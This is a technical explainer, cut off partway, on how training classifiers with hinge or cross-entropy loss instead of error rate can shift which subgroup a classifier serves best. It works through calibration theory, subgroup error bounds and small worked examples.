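# Surrogate-loss mismatch in classification: how hinge and cross-entropy losses can shift which subgroup a classifier serves best

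## What is the gap between classification error and the loss a classifier is trained on?

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and not spam, or disease and no disease. Machine learning builds such rules from examples whose correct class is already known. People usually judge the finished classifier by its error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong. Training almost always minimises the average of a surrogate loss instead, a smoother quantity that computers can handle efficiently. Often this substitution does no harm, but the classifier with the lowest average surrogate loss may not have the lowest error rate. This is called surrogate-loss mismatch, and the extra mistakes may fall more heavily on some people in the data than on others.

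### Scores, margins and three losses

Most classifiers compute a real number f(x), the score, from the features x of a case (its measurements, written as numbers). The sign of the score is the predicted label, +1 or −1. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, f(x) = w·x + b. The points with score zero form a straight line when there are two features and a hyperplane when there are more. Theorists call this kind of classifier a halfspace.

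The margin, y·f(x), is the score multiplied by the true label y. If the true label is −1, a score of 2 gives a margin of −2, so the prediction is wrong by some distance. A score of −0.1 gives a margin of 0.1, so the prediction is only just right.

A loss function turns the margin into a penalty. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is the loss of support vector machines, a classic family of linear classifiers. Cross-entropy, which for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is the loss of logistic regression and, in its many-class form, of most neural-network classifiers. The table counts a margin of exactly zero as a mistake, following *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014).

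| Margin | Zero-one loss | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 3.05 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The cross-entropy column comes from probabilities. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into the model's probability for the label +1, and cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. At margin −3, that probability is about 0.047, so the loss is about 3.05.

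The risk of a classifier is its expected loss over the whole population, as opposed to its average loss over the training examples. Excess risk is the difference between that risk and the lowest achievable risk. The model class is the set of score functions that training may choose from, for example all linear functions of the features. The model class matters because, as Zhong (2025) points out in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, the classical guarantee for surrogates concerns the class of all functions and loses its relevance for any narrower class, and practitioners always train with a narrower class.

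### Why training uses a stand-in

Modern training uses gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Grosse explains in *Lecture 1, Part 3* why this fails for the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes. A tiny change in a weight almost never flips a prediction, so the number of mistakes stays the same, the gradient is zero, and the weights don't move. At the points where a prediction does flip, the loss jumps and has no gradient.

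If some hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, finding one is easy. If none does, finding the one with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it in reasonable time on every dataset unless P = NP. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves a stronger result. Suppose the features are yes/no answers and a simple rule of the form "A and B and not C" is right on 99% of the examples. Every such rule is a halfspace, so a linear classifier with 99% accuracy exists. It is still NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51%, even though giving every example the more common label is right on at least 50%.

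Minimizing classification error seems to remain hard even when the inputs follow a simple distribution. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) studied linear boundaries through the origin, with inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and arbitrary labels. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error rate within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the best such boundary's, for any c > 0. The proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

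These are worst-case results. It is possible to minimise mistakes directly on small problems, but the approach doesn't scale. A hyperplane can split N examples in only finitely many ways, and it is enough to check the hyperplanes that pass through D of the points, where D is the number of features. With 1,000 examples and two features, that makes 499,500 candidates, which a computer can check easily. With ten features, it makes about 2.6 × 10^23. According to He, Miao and Little (2025) in *Deep-ICE*, the best exact algorithm for linear classifiers takes time of order N^(D+1). They extended exact minimisation to small two-layer neural networks and solved one problem with about 122 billion configurations within minutes.

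Hinge loss and cross-entropy avoid the obstacle because they are convex, meaning that a straight segment between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. For a linear model, any local minimum is therefore a global one, so following the slope downhill works. With a neural network, the problem is no longer convex in the weights, but the surrogate still provides a usable gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also require the surrogate to be at least as large as the zero-one loss everywhere, so that a small surrogate risk guarantees a small error rate. The hinge loss meets this requirement. Cross-entropy as written falls slightly short, because it is 0.69 at margin 0, where the zero-one loss is 1, but dividing it by ln 2 fixes this without changing which classifier minimises it.

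The guarantee that follows has a hole in it. For hinge loss, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David bound the error rate of the trained classifier by a sum of three terms:

lowest error rate in the model class + (lowest hinge risk in the class − lowest error rate in the class) + sampling error

The middle term is the part of the bound due to the surrogate. It depends on the data and can be large enough to make the bound useless. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) constructs data on which the surrogate's minimiser gets nearly everything wrong, although another linear classifier gets nearly everything right. The bound also applies only to the population as a whole, so it doesn't limit how the extra mistakes divide among groups.

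### Where the losses disagree

In the top two rows of the table, the zero-one loss is the same at margins −1 and −3 because both are mistakes. From −1 to −3, the hinge loss doubles and cross-entropy more than doubles. Further out, both grow by about one unit for every unit of distance on the wrong side. One mistake at margin −9 has a hinge loss of 10, as much as five mistakes at margin −1. Its cross-entropy loss is as much as that of nearly seven mistakes at margin −1.

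Minimising errors and minimising hinge loss can therefore lead to different boundaries. A procedure that minimises errors would leave the case at −9 misclassified and fit the boundary to the cases it can still get right. A procedure that minimises hinge loss may tilt the boundary to move that case from −9 to −5, even though the case stays misclassified and the tilt causes a few new errors close to the boundary.

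The losses also differ for correctly classified cases. Hinge loss is zero from margin 1 onwards, so a case beyond that margin has no further influence on training. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so increasing the margin of a correct case always lowers the loss slightly. The zero-one loss does not depend on the size of the margin. Doubling every weight in the model doubles every margin but changes no predicted label.

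The penalty for distance helps a classifier learn from its worst mistakes. Grosse compares cross-entropy with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, which levels off for very bad predictions. For a positive case with a score of −5, the slope of the squared loss is only about −0.0066, so the mistake hardly affects training. Cross-entropy separates a probability of 0.01 for the true label (loss 4.6) from one of 0.00001 (loss 11.5), which gives training a clear signal to improve. Grosse adds that a model trained on the flatter loss can learn to ignore mislabelled examples, so there is a trade-off between robustness to hopeless cases and a strong training signal.

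If most of the cases far on the wrong side of the decision boundary belong to one group, that group has more influence on the trained classifier than its size alone would give it. Changing the loss can change that influence, and so reverse the ranking of groups by how well the classifier serves them.

### Accuracy by subgroup

A subgroup is a part of the population, defined by something other than the label alone, for which accuracy is measured separately, such as patients of one hospital, speakers of one dialect, or photographs taken at night. Subgroup accuracy is one minus the average zero-one loss within the subgroup, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any subgroup. Overall accuracy is an average weighted by subgroup size, so it can hide poor accuracy in a small subgroup. If 90% of people belong to a group with 99% accuracy and the other 10% to a group with 60%, overall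 accuracy is 95.1%. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, found that accuracy in predicting the mortality of cancer patients in critical care varied by as much as 20% between protected groups.

Subgroups are different from label classes, though the two are easily confused. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes a classifier that predicts, for every individual, no fatal traffic accident in the next year. It is highly accurate but worthless because it misses every positive case. This is a failure on a class, and it can happen in a population with no meaningful subgroups. The remedies also differ. Adding a positive constant to every score raises the margin of every positive case and lowers the margin of every negative one, so it helps one class at the expense of the other. A subgroup normally contains both labels, so the same shift helps some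 of its members and hurts others. Some studies define groups partly by label, such as positive cases from one hospital. These are still subgroups because the label alone does not define them.

### Two groups and one line

Raising a classifier's accuracy on one group can lower it on another even without a surrogate loss. *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example with two features, x1 and x2. The second feature, x2, is 1 for the majority group and 2 for the minority. The true label is the sign of x1 in the majority and the opposite sign in the minority. Suppose also that half of each group has x1 above zero.

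A linear classifier predicts the sign of w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. Within one group x2 is constant, so the classifier reduces to a cut-off on x1, with +1 predicted on one side. The cut-off can differ between the groups through w2 and b, but both groups share w1, so +1 is predicted on the same side in both. If w1 is positive, that side is the right, which is correct for the majority and backwards for the minority. Accuracy on the minority is then at most 50%, reached when the cut-off lies beyond all the minority's data and every member gets the same label. A negative w1 reverses the roles of the two groups, and w1 = 0 gives 50% in each, so no linear classifier exceeds 50% accuracy on both.

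The classifier with the fewest mistakes therefore gets 100% of the majority right and 50% of the minority. This happens because no classifier in the model class gets everyone right, not because of a problem with the loss, the amount of data or the labels. A richer class removes the conflict. With the product x1·x2 as an extra feature, the score 3·x1 − 2·x1·x2 equals x1 in the majority and −x1 in the minority, so it classifies everyone correctly. Training a separate classifier for each group, as Dwork and colleagues propose, has the same effect.

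The conflict extends beyond this artificial example. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for both linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, there are populations in which any single classifier leaves some group at least 25 percentage points worse off than another classifier from the same class would.

### Four sources of a group gap

Low accuracy in one group can thus have causes unrelated to the surrogate loss. One way to separate the causes is to imagine a series of classifiers from the same model class and track one group's error rate from each classifier to the next.

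| Classifier | What it minimises | Source of the change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the group alone | Zero-one loss on that group, true labels | (starting point) |
| A | Zero-one loss on the whole population, true labels | Competition inside the model class |
| B | Surrogate loss on the whole population, true labels | The surrogate |
| C | Surrogate loss on the whole population, labels as recorded | Wrong labels |
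| D | Surrogate loss on the training sample, labels as recorded | Limited data |

The group's error rate under D, the classifier actually trained, is its starting point plus the four changes. In the two-group example, the minority starts at zero error, and the first step raises its error by 50 percentage points. The first step can never lower a group's error. The second step can, but A makes the fewest mistakes overall, so if B makes fewer than A in one group, it must make at least that many more in the others. The last two steps can raise or lower a group's error, and their sizes depend somewhat on their order.

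The lowest achievable error can also differ between groups, because the available features may predict the outcome better for one group than for another. No choice of loss will change that. Chen and colleagues call this part "noise", by which they mean outcomes that the features leave undetermined, not wrongly recorded labels. Their own decomposition splits a group gap into noise, bias and variance. Variance corresponds to limited data. Bias compares the model's typical prediction with the best possible one, so it combines the limits of the model class with the effect of the surrogate, and a practitioner cannot tell from a large bias term which of the two to fix.

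In practice, D is usually the only classifier in the table that we can observe. On small problems, an exact solver can find the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, which approximates A if the sample is representative and the labels are right. Otherwise, the usual experiment is to swap one loss for another, retrain on the same data and compare group accuracies. The noise term cancels in this comparison, as Chen and colleagues note, and so does everything else the two runs share. But a small sample or wrong labels may affect the two classifiers differently, so a shift in group accuracy can be attributed to surrogate-loss mismatch only when the sample is large and the labels are reliable.

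## When does minimising hinge loss or cross-entropy also minimise errors in every group?

Replacing the zero-one loss with hinge loss or cross-entropy does not raise any group's error rate, apart from the effect of ties, if the model class contains every function of the features and training reaches the exact minimum of the surrogate risk. If training stops slightly short of the minimum, the increase in each group's error rate is still bounded, provided the features identify the group. With a narrower model class, such as linear functions, there is almost no guarantee for a small group.

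### Choosing the score one case at a time

Cases with identical features can have different labels. Let η be the share of them with the label +1. Labelling all of them +1 gives an error rate of 1 − η, and labelling them −1 gives η, so the better label is +1 when η is above ½ and −1 when it is below. The Bayes classifier picks the better label for every set of features, and no other function of the features makes fewer mistakes. Picking the worse label raises the error rate on these cases by |2η − 1|, for example from 30% to 70% when η = 0.7.

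If the model class contains all functions, training can set the score for each combination of features x without affecting the score anywhere else. Write φ for the surrogate as a function of the margin. A score of s then has the expected loss

η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s)

For hinge loss and scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss is 1 − (2η − 1)·s, a straight line in s. It is lowest at s = 1 if η is above ½ and at s = −1 if η is below ½. Raising s above 1 leaves the loss on positive cases at zero and increases the loss on negative ones. The best score is therefore +1 or −1, and it is +1 whether η is 0.51 or 0.99.

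For cross-entropy, the slope of the expected loss is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) − η. The slope is zero when the model's probability for the label +1 equals η, which happens when the score s is the log-odds, ln(η/(1 − η)). This score is about 0.85 for η = 0.7 and 0.04 for η = 0.51. It is positive exactly when η is above ½, so minimising cross-entropy, like minimising hinge loss, gives the same labels as the Bayes classifier.

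In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) worked out which other losses have this property. They call a surrogate classification-calibrated if, whenever η differs from ½, the lowest expected loss is strictly higher when the score must be zero or have the wrong sign. They proved that a convex φ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at 0 with φ′(0) < 0. The slope of the expected loss at s = 0 is (2η − 1)·φ′(0), so when φ′(0) is negative, moving the score from 0 towards the likelier label lowers the loss. Convexity rules out a better score on the other side.

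Hinge loss passes the test because its slope at zero is −1, and its corner at margin 1 doesn't affect the result. Cross-entropy also passes, with a slope of −½, and *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) uses the same test to justify training networks with it. A loss with a corner at zero can fail even if it is convex and always decreasing. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that equals e^(−2·margin) for margins up to zero and e^(−margin) above. Its best score is exactly 0 for every η between ⅓ and ⅔, so minimising it gives a 60% case and a 40% case the same score. The theorem covers only the plain average loss, so an objective with an added fairness term needs its own analysis.

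### Stopping short of the minimum

Real training only gets close to the minimum. Bartlett and colleagues therefore also proved a bound that converts excess surrogate risk into excess error:

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk

For a convex, classification-calibrated loss, ψ(θ) is φ(0) minus the lowest expected loss at η = (1 + θ)/2. The lowest expected hinge loss there is 1 − θ, so ψ(θ) = θ. For cross-entropy the calculation gives

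ψ(θ) = [(1 + θ)·ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ)·ln(1 − θ)]/2

which is close to θ²/2 when θ is small. Zhong gives the convenient form that excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy.

The proof considers each value x of the features separately. Predicting the wrong label at x adds |2η − 1| to the error rate there. Among the scores on the wrong side, 0 adds the least to the surrogate risk, namely ψ(|2η − 1|). Because ψ is convex, averaging over all x gives the bound.

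With an excess surrogate risk of 0.005, the excess error is at most 0.005 for hinge loss and about 0.10 for cross-entropy. An excess error of about 0.10 can actually occur with cross-entropy. Suppose 55% of people have the label +1 whatever their features, and the model gives everyone a probability just under 50%. Its excess cross-entropy is only 0.005, but it labels everyone −1 and is wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%. Bartlett and colleagues show that no better bound of this form is possible for any loss. Comparing the two losses needs some care, though, because an excess of 0.005 may be easier to reach with one than with the other.

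Their theorem is about the whole population, but the same proof gives a version for any group that the features identify, meaning that nobody outside the group has the same features as a member. The excess surrogate risk at each x is never negative, so a good fit elsewhere cannot cancel a bad fit in the group. In the worst case, the whole excess comes from the group. If the group is 10% of the population, an overall excess of 0.005 may therefore be an excess of 0.05 among its members.

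| Share of the population | Largest possible excess surrogate risk in the group | Bound on excess error, hinge | Bound on excess error, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

The cross-entropy figure for the 10% group is also attainable, by a model that is perfect for everyone else but gives each group member a probability just under 50% when the true probability is 65.7%. The group's error rate is then 65.7% instead of 34.3%, yet the overall cross-entropy is within 0.005 of the best achievable.

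Low noise tightens the cross-entropy bound. Bartlett and colleagues prove this for populations in which η is rarely close to ½, and their argument also applies within a group. Suppose η is at least 0.8 or at most 0.2 for every member. A member given the wrong label then has an excess cross-entropy of at least ψ(0.6) ≈ 0.193, and the group's excess error is at most about 3.1 times its excess cross-entropy. For the 10% group, the bound falls from 0.31 to 0.16. A group whose outcomes are hard to predict therefore has both a higher unavoidable error rate and a weaker guarantee.

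When the features identify every group, a single classifier is best for all of them, but two models that come equally close to it overall can have very different error rates on a given group. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, describe a similar problem with ranking metrics. Two metrics can have the same ideal predictor and still move in opposite directions as a model approaches it during training.

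### When the features do not identify the group

The features don't have to include a field for the group, since the wording of a message may be enough to reveal its writer's dialect. But if members and outsiders have identical features, every model must give them the same score, and the argument for groups no longer holds.

The Bayes classifier itself may be bad for the group. Suppose that 90% of the cases at some x belong to a majority and 10% to a minority, and that 80% of the majority cases but only 20% of the minority cases have the label +1. Overall, 74% of the cases at x have the label +1, so hinge loss, cross-entropy and the zero-one loss all lead to predicting +1. That prediction is wrong for 80% of the minority cases, while the opposite label would be wrong for only 20% of them. Changing the surrogate won't help here, and the remedy is to add a feature that separates the groups.

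A second problem arises when a model stops just short of the minimum. Suppose everyone has the same features, and the whole minority and 44.7% of the majority have the label +1. The overall share of +1 labels is then 50.25%, so the best single label is +1, which gives the minority an error rate of zero. A model with a score just below 0 has an excess hinge risk of only 0.005, but it labels everyone −1 and gets the entire minority wrong. With identifying features, the same excess could have raised the minority's error rate by at most 5 percentage points. The majority's error rate falls by 10.6 points, which almost offsets the minority's extra errors in the overall error rate. If the overall share is exactly 50%, a model can minimise the hinge risk exactly and still get either all or none of the minority wrong.

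### Model classes that leave functions out

In a linear model, changing the score at one x changes it at others, so calibration guarantees much less. Ben-David and colleagues point out that calibration is relevant only when the Bayes classifier belongs to the model class.

In the two-group example of Dwork and colleagues, where x1 points to opposite labels in the two groups, minimising cross-entropy leads to more errors. Suppose the minority is 10% of the population and x1 is +1 or −1 equally often in each group. The linear classifier with the fewest mistakes has an error rate of 5%, all of it in the minority. The one with the lowest cross-entropy has the score 2.2·x1 and ignores x2, the feature that distinguishes the groups. It misclassifies the whole minority, so its error rate is 10%.

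The reason is convexity. To classify half of the minority correctly, the model would have to shift all the minority's scores in one direction. This pushes the other half further onto the wrong side, and each step raises the loss on that half by more than it lowers the loss on the first. With hinge loss, however, the increase and decrease are exactly equal over a wide range, so this example has many minimisers, some of which get half of the minority right and some none of it. With other data, a restricted class of models can reverse the ranking of the groups.

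For a restricted class of models H, a surrogate is H-consistent if approaching the lowest surrogate risk within H also means approaching the lowest error rate within H. Long and Servedio proposed a version of this idea in 2013 for problems in which some model in H makes no mistakes. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) reports Long and Servedio's finding that a loss with the classical guarantee can leave a constant error rate where a loss without it drives the error towards zero. Zhang and Agarwal showed in 2020 that enlarging the class can help. According to Zhong, they recovered H-consistency for linear models, using a surrogate that otherwise lacks it, by training over certain piecewise linear scoring functions.

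Ben-David and colleagues note that, with two labels, every classification-calibrated convex loss leads to zero error if some linear classifier gets every case right. Problems start when even the best linear classifier gets some cases wrong.

Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced a bound for this situation in 2022:

excess error within the class + zero-one gap ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk within the class + surrogate gap)

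Γ is an increasing function, and for linear models with unbounded weights it is the inverse of ψ. Each "gap" is a minimisability gap, which is the lowest risk that any one function in the class achieves minus the average loss if we could pick the best function from the class separately for each x. The gap is zero when the class contains all functions, and large when a good score at one x forces a bad one at another.

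In the two-group example, a separate function for each x would bring the cross-entropy down to zero, but the best single linear function has a risk of 0.325. With this surrogate gap of 0.325, the bound allows an error rate of up to 76%, while the actual rate is 10%. For hinge loss, the gap is 0.2 and the bound allows 20%. Dividing the gaps by the minority's 10% share gives 3.25 for cross-entropy and 2 for hinge loss. The bounds don't limit the minority's error rate at these values, because they stop being informative above 0.69 and 1 respectively.

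An unrestricted linear model can produce any score at any single x, so averaging the lowest expected loss at each x gives the same value as for the class of all functions. The bound is then a rearrangement of the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues and adds no information about linear models. It does add information when the weights are bounded, a case that Zhong also covers. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training can shrink the excess surrogate risk but not the gap, and that minimising surrogate risk within the class doesn't guarantee the lowest error rate. Zhong writes that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize" the gap.

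Mao and colleagues show that the gap disappears when some function in the class matches the surrogate's best score at every x. For cross-entropy, the class must contain the log-odds. A linear model can satisfy this if the log-odds are a linear function of the features, with the same weights in every group. For hinge loss, the class must contain a function that jumps between −1 and +1, which a linear function of a continuous feature cannot do. So although the ψ bound favours hinge loss, a correctly specified logistic regression reaches the Bayes classifier, whereas a linear support vector machine has no such guarantee. Mao and colleagues also argue that the gap disappears for neural networks complex enough to fit the problem without mistakes.

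### How hinge loss compares with other convex losses

Ben-David and colleagues asked how high the error rate of a surrogate's minimiser can be when some linear classifier is known to be good, without using the gap or the Bayes classifier. In a one-feature example, the minimiser gets nearly every case wrong. The feature is −1 or +1 for 1% of cases, which have labels of the opposite sign, and −0.01 or +0.01 for the other 99%, which have labels of the same sign. Predicting the sign of the feature is wrong for only 1% of cases. But changing the slope barely moves the scores of the 99% and moves those of the distant 1% a lot. The hinge minimiser therefore has a negative slope, which fits the distant 1% and gets the other 99% wrong.

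They then required the good classifier to be right by a clear distance. Suppose all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, the weights have length at most B, and a share ν of cases, called the margin error, have a margin below 1. All other cases are then at least 1/B from the boundary on the correct side, and the hinge minimiser has an error rate of at most (B + 1)·ν. To prove this, leave the constant term aside. No score then exceeds B in size, so the good classifier's hinge loss is at most B + 1 on a share ν of the cases and zero on the rest. The minimiser's hinge risk can't be higher than the good classifier's, and its error rate can't exceed its hinge risk.

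No convex loss can improve on hinge loss's guarantee by more than a factor of two. For every convex loss, Ben-David and colleagues construct data that meet the same conditions and on which the minimiser's error rate is at least (B + 1)·ν/2, or 50% if that is lower. With B = 9 and ν = 1%, hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 10%, and no convex loss can guarantee less than 5%. Their lower bound for cross-entropy also grows in proportion to B when B is large. For squared hinge loss it grows with B², and for exponential loss, e^(−margin), it grows exponentially. They cite a 2011 result by Long and Servedio that training methods that can return a non-linear classifier can improve on convex losses, but only by a logarithmic factor.

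These are worst cases over all datasets, so hinge loss may not beat squared hinge loss on a particular dataset. Even with an overall error rate of at most 10%, a classifier could misclassify every member of a group that makes up 10% of the population.

### Faster rates from smooth losses

The square root in the cross-entropy bound is typical of smooth losses. Mao and colleagues proved that ψ(θ) is proportional to θ² near zero for every convex, decreasing margin loss whose second derivative is continuous and positive at margin 0. If η is only slightly above ½, such a loss has its best score only slightly above 0, and the expected loss is so flat between 0 and that score that a score with the wrong sign increases it very little. Hinge loss is linear around zero and has its best score at 1, so a wrong sign increases the expected loss much more. Frongillo and Waggoner had shown in 2021 that calibrated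 piecewise-linear losses have linear bounds.

Hinge loss is slower to optimise, which offsets this advantage. As Mohri and Zhong (2026) explain in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, standard guarantees after T steps put the excess risk at order 1/√T for a loss with corners, such as hinge, and 1/T for a smooth one, such as cross-entropy. Once these rates are converted into excess error, both are 1/√T, because hinge loss keeps its rate while cross-entropy's slows from 1/T. *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) had already analysed optimisation, sampling and conversion to classification error together, because improving one can worsen another.

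Until recently, many researchers thought that a convex smooth loss could not have a linear bound. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) constructs losses that do. With more than two classes, though, using them means solving a small optimisation problem at each training step. Mohri and Zhong give explicit formulas. In the version built from cross-entropy, the loss is

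- 1 + 2·ln 2 − margin, for margins between −1 and 1
- 2·ln(1 + e^(1 − margin)), for margins above 1
- 2 + 2·ln(1 + e^(−1 − margin)), for margins below −1

A one-sided variant keeps the straight line for all margins below 1. Its pieces join without corners, but its second derivative at 0 is zero, so the square-root result of Mao and colleagues doesn't apply. As with hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk. If a group makes up 10% of the data and the features identify it, an overall excess surrogate risk of 0.005 again limits the group's excess error to 0.05, compared with 0.31 for cross-entropy.

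Mohri and Zhong confirmed the rates by exact calculation on a problem with a single value of η close to ½. They also varied the width of the straight section. If it runs from −τ to τ, the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by τ, and with τ = 0.00001 the loss behaved like cross-entropy again. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they corrupted 40% of the labels, mostly on ambiguous images. They report only overall accuracy, which was 75.5% for the one-sided loss and 72.9% for cross-entropy. They attribute the gain to the constant slope, which limits the influence of mislabelled images, so the gain is not evidence about the faster rate.

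A linear rate does not remove the minimisability gap either. In the two-group example, a linear classifier that gets half of the minority right and one that gets none of it right can both exactly minimise the one-sided loss, as they can with hinge loss.

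## How can the choice of loss alone change which group is served best?

When a restricted model cannot classify every group correctly, the loss determines which group it gets wrong. The minimiser of a convex surrogate depends on how large each group's feature values are, so a small group with large values can outweigh a bigger group with small ones. The two worked examples below are artificial. They use the whole population, correct labels and training that reaches the exact minimum, so neither small samples nor labelling errors affect the results.

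### Two groups and one weight

In a simple example, a model has one feature and one weight, f(x) = wx. Group A is 70% of people, all with x = 1 and the label +1. Group B is the other 30%, all with x = m and the label −1, for some positive m. Because x is positive in both groups, a positive w labels everyone +1 and a negative w labels everyone −1, so either way the model misclassifies one whole group. Whatever m is, a positive w gives the lowest error rate, 30%, by misclassifying only group B.

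For a surrogate φ, the risk is

R(w) = 0.7·φ(w) + 0.3·φ(−mw)

and its slope at w = 0 is

R′(0) = φ′(0)·(0.7 − 0.3m)

Suppose φ is convex and φ′(0) is negative, as for hinge loss and cross-entropy. R is then convex too, so its minimum lies on the downhill side of zero. Which side is downhill depends on whether 0.7 × 1 or 0.3 × m is larger, where each product is a group's share times the magnitude of its feature. If m is below 7/3, the minimum has a positive w and A is served. If m is above 7/3, the minimum has a negative w and B is served at A's expense.

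The shape of the loss affects only the size of the weight. At m = 3 the minimisers are as follows.

| Loss | Weight w | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | any positive number | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Hinge | −0.333 | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Cross-entropy | −0.119 | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Exponential, e^(−margin) | −0.063 | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Squared, (1 − margin)² | −0.059 | 0% | 100% | 70% |

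For hinge loss, the slope of the risk is −0.7 to the left of w = −1/3 and +0.2 just to the right, so the minimum is at −1/3. For cross-entropy, the slope is zero when 0.7/(1 + e^w) = 0.9/(1 + e^(−3w)), which happens at about w = −0.119, where both sides are about 0.371. All four surrogates are classification-calibrated, but the calibration guarantee is for model classes that contain the Bayes classifier, and this one doesn't.

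The cross-entropy model hardly fits the data. It gives A a 47% probability of the label +1 and B a 41% probability. Its risk is 0.687, against 0.693 for a model that gives everyone 50%, yet everyone's predicted label depends on that small improvement. Hinge loss switches more abruptly, with its best weight jumping from 1 to about −0.43 as m passes 7/3. Moving B from 2.3 to 2.4 therefore changes the predictions for A from all correct to all wrong.

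### Distant cases and the scale of the features

In a linear model, the size of a group's contribution to the gradient for a weight is the product of its share of the data, the magnitude of its feature value and the slope of the loss at its margin. At w = 0 every margin is zero, so the slope is the same for every group and the contributions differ only by share times feature magnitude. The zero-one loss produces no such gradient, which is why Bonyadi and Reutens (2018), in *Optimal-margin evolutionary classifier*, call it robust to outliers.

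A case's distance from the boundary matters mainly when the case is on the wrong side. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) shows that in ordinary logistic regression the influence of a distant case on the correct side (a "good" leverage point) vanishes, while a distant misclassified case (a "bad" leverage point) has a large influence. Group B is a bad leverage point when w is positive and a good one when w is negative.

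Bad leverage points also shrink the weights. In a one-feature example, *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) adds five and then ten outliers to one class, and the slope of the logistic regression shrinks towards zero, a failure known as implosion. The same shrinkage happens here before the switch. With A alone, cross-entropy would increase w without limit, but with B at m = 2 the best weight is only 0.106, and at m = 3 it is negative.

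Multiplying everyone's feature by ten doesn't change which group is served best, because only the ratio between the groups' features matters. Multiplying just one group's feature can change it. Suppose x is a length that is the same for everyone, but A's clinic records it in yards and B's records it in feet. B's feature is then 3 instead of 1, and both surrogates switch from serving A to serving B, although the classifier with the fewest errors still serves A.

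Other routine transformations also change the result. Replacing x with ln(1 + x) puts A at 0.69 and B at 1.39. The ratio is then 2, below 7/3, so the result reverses again and the classifier serves A. Subtracting the population average of 1.6 puts A at −0.6 and B at 1.4, and a negative weight then classifies both groups correctly. Adding an intercept has the same effect, since f(x) = 2 − x gives A a score of 1 and B a score of −1. The conflict in this example therefore arises only because the model has no constant term, which few practitioners would leave out.

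In the example so far, group and label coincide, so A and B look like classes instead of subgroups. A slightly different version separates group from label by giving half of A the feature −1 with the label −1, and half of B the feature −3 with the label +1. Each group then contains both labels equally often, and the right rule is the sign of x in A and the opposite sign in B. Without an intercept, every margin is the same as before, and adding an intercept does not help.

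This is the two-group conflict of Dwork and colleagues without the feature that identifies the group, and with B three times as far from zero as A. The linear classifier with the fewest errors classifies all of A correctly and all of B incorrectly, for an error rate of 30%. Because the data are symmetric, intercepts of b and −b give the same surrogate risk, and by convexity an intercept of zero is at least as good as either. Minimising the surrogate loss therefore still gives w = −1/3 for hinge loss and w = −0.119 for cross-entropy. Both classifiers get all of B right and all of A wrong, for an error rate of 70%. A richer model class resolves the conflict. The score 4x − x³ is 3 at x = 1 and −15 at x = 3, and the signs reverse at x = −1 and x = −3, so it classifies everyone correctly.

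Multiplying share by magnitude also explains the one-feature example of Ben-David and colleagues, in which a distant 1% of cases reverses the classifier for the other 99%. The distant cases contribute 1% × 1 = 0.01, slightly more than the 99% × 0.01 = 0.0099 from the rest.

### Three groups on a line

With two groups and one weight, every convex surrogate picks the same group. With three groups and an intercept, hinge loss and cross-entropy can disagree with each other. Let f(x) = wx + b, and let the population be

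- A: 40% of people, x = 0, label +1
- B: 35% of people, x = 1, label −1
- C: 25% of people, x = K, label +1, with K above 1

The labels run +, −, + along the line, and a linear score changes sign only once, so it misclassifies at least one group. The error rate is 25% if that group is C, 35% if it is B and 40% if it is A. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore misclassifies C, wherever C lies.

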